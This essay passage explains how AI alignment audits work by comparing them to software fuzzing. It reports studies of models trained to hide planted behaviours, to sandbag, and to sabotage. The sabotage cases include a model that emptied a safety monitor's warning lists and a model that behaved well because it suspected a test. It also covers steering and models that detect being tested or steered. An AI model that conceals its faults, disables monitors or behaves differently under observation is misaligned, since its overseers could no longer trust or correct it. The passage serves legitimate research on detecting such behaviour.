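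Anthropic later gave the same game to an automated investigator that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single investigator succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic identified interpretability tools and training-data search as the keys to success. Both rates may be lower in other settings, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing the investigator.

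These results suggest that internal information helps by giving the investigator a hypothesis to test. In one example, an internal feature led the investigator to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and questioning the model confirmed it. Similarly, a security researcher might notice suspicious code and write an input to test it.

### AuditBench

A larger test, *AuditBench*, gives less encouraging results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of a language model, making 56 models, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviours. These included flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for one country's interests. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

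Plain questioning succeeded in 35.5% of the runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It prompts another model to write a batch of varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results, which in effect automates seed writing. When the investigator had to write these inputs itself, it did no better than with plain questioning, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

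Five tools used internal information. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change from plain questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Imitating answers that conceal it | +6.7 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Imitating answers that conceal it | less than 1 point |
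| Documents describing it | Also penalising confessions | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Also penalising confessions | −3.8 points |

A tool can lower the investigator's success rate by distracting it. One of the five tools adds a pattern associated with honest answers to the model's internal activity. The altered model often produced confessions to faults it didn't have, and the investigator pursued them. The investigator succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with this tool. The false confessions resemble the false-positive crashes that can occur after someone removes a necessary check from a program.

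Other internal tools provided useful evidence in some cases. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. In one model that criticised AI regulation, it found features related to regulation and criticism of government. The investigator then asked about specific policies and identified the behaviour in eight of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 without the tool. But with either of two tools that use no internal information, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

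In another case, the sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests. This was a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues describe this as a gap between the evidence a tool provides and what an investigator does with it. People reading Fuzz Introspector's reports on blockers face a similar gap.

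Internal tools can also miss a behaviour because of the inputs used to collect their data. In AuditBench, the sparse autoencoder and two other internal tools read the model's activity on 50 general prompts. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped to find it, probably because the general prompts activated little that was specific to Anthropic researchers. Another tool had the target model write messages from imaginary users, some of whom claimed to work at Anthropic. Using this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, because those claims supplied a starting point.

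Petri's results depend on seeds in the same way. The researchers ran it with 106 default seeds and gave the transcripts to the investigator, whose overall success rate fell to 30.9%. For models that agreed with users' mistakes, success rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. For models that withheld information to protect animals, it fell from 60 to 37. Many of the seeds involved opportunities for serious sabotage, and the investigator relied on the transcripts instead of exploring other possibilities.

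AuditBench shows that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better search, and that more varied inputs can help more. It doesn't show that interpretability is of little use in general, because its main results come from one base model and one fairly small investigator. Planting a behaviour through extra training may also leave internal traces that naturally arising flaws lack, which would make the tests too easy for tools that use internals.

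In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied the harder problem of models that hide their abilities during tests. Investigators examined five models, some of which had harmless but suspicious habits meant to mislead the investigators. They classified one model correctly at first, and two after they could also retrain the models. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected one deceptive model more clearly than questioning did, but they also raised false alarms on harmless models. The experiment had only one team and too few models to establish how often such classifiers would work.

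### Judging without a crash

When AddressSanitizer reports a write outside a buffer, the memory error is real, even if a faulty harness caused it. Most harmful behaviour in a language model has no comparable sign. Even whistleblowing, for example, isn't always wrong, so a judge must decide whether it was appropriate in the situation. Red-teaming therefore requires understanding what correct behaviour is far more often than fuzzing does.

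Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, show how an overall assessment can miss evidence that a judge has found. They prepared five versions of Claude and trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, but didn't teach them to hide it. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur replaced the monitor's lists of warning signs with empty ones, so the monitor stopped crashing but could no longer detect anything.

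An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seeds. Its overall report and average scores identified only one of the three sabotaging models. The judge had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but combining the scores hid it because even the harmless models behaved erratically. A human researcher read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

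A fuzzer avoids this problem because it saves each crashing input separately, so a thousand normal runs don't make one overflow less serious. Auditors could also save strong evidence of sabotage separately, but someone would still have to distinguish it from the judge's mistakes. The human researcher in this experiment normally does the same job in Anthropic's audits, so the result doesn't show how well a less experienced person would do.

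### When the target recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Its suspicion then works like a fuzz blocker, because it keeps the harmful behaviour from appearing however long the test runs. One of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment received an improper order to release another AI model. In its written reasoning, it considered complying to harm Anthropic, but it also reasoned that the order might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust. It looked for the supposed authorisation, found none, and refused. Someone who saw only the final answer would have considered the model trustworthy.

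People can try to remove this blocker by making the test more realistic. Anthropic revised Petri's seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of suspicion by a median of 47.3%. The seed revisions alone reduced them by 21.7%, and the classifier alone by 37.2%.

Some suspicious details are necessary, though. A scenario may have to give the model unusual authority to test whether it would misuse that authority. An inconsistent reply from a simulated tool has no such purpose, so removing it improves the test. Similarly, a checksum test can be removed when patching a fuzzing target, but a size check has to stay. The revised Petri scenarios also made some opportunities for misconduct so inconspicuous that models missed them. A lower rate of misconduct can therefore mean that models no longer faced the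 decision the test was meant to examine.

Petri 3.0 addresses the environment as well as the seeds. According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can test the target with its real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. This is like correcting a harness so that it calls a library the way real programs do.

Interpretability may be especially useful for detecting this blocker. Anthropic measured only the suspicion that models put into words and had no firm evidence of how much went unspoken. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could detect suspicion of testing in the internal activity of all six models studied, although the models expressed only part of it in their answers. Asking a model afterwards is less informative because its answer doesn't show whether it recognised the test while responding to the original prompt, as *A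 Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out.

Researchers can also try to reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested by steering it, or directly changing its internal activity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that adds type hints (notes on the kinds of data a program uses) to Python code only when it detects a test. Steering the model towards its normal state made it add fewer hints. This is a useful check because the hints are visible in the code. The paper also cites results in which steering changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and even in different directions, depending on the model. An auditor therefore can't correct a test score by a standard amount.

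Steering can also leave a trace that the target can detect. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect when someone had added a pattern to their internal activity. The best detected 95.5% of these changes with no false alarms on unmodified inputs. The training made the models more susceptible to steering. But an auditor who steers a model to make it behave as it would in normal use may introduce a new sign that it is being tested.
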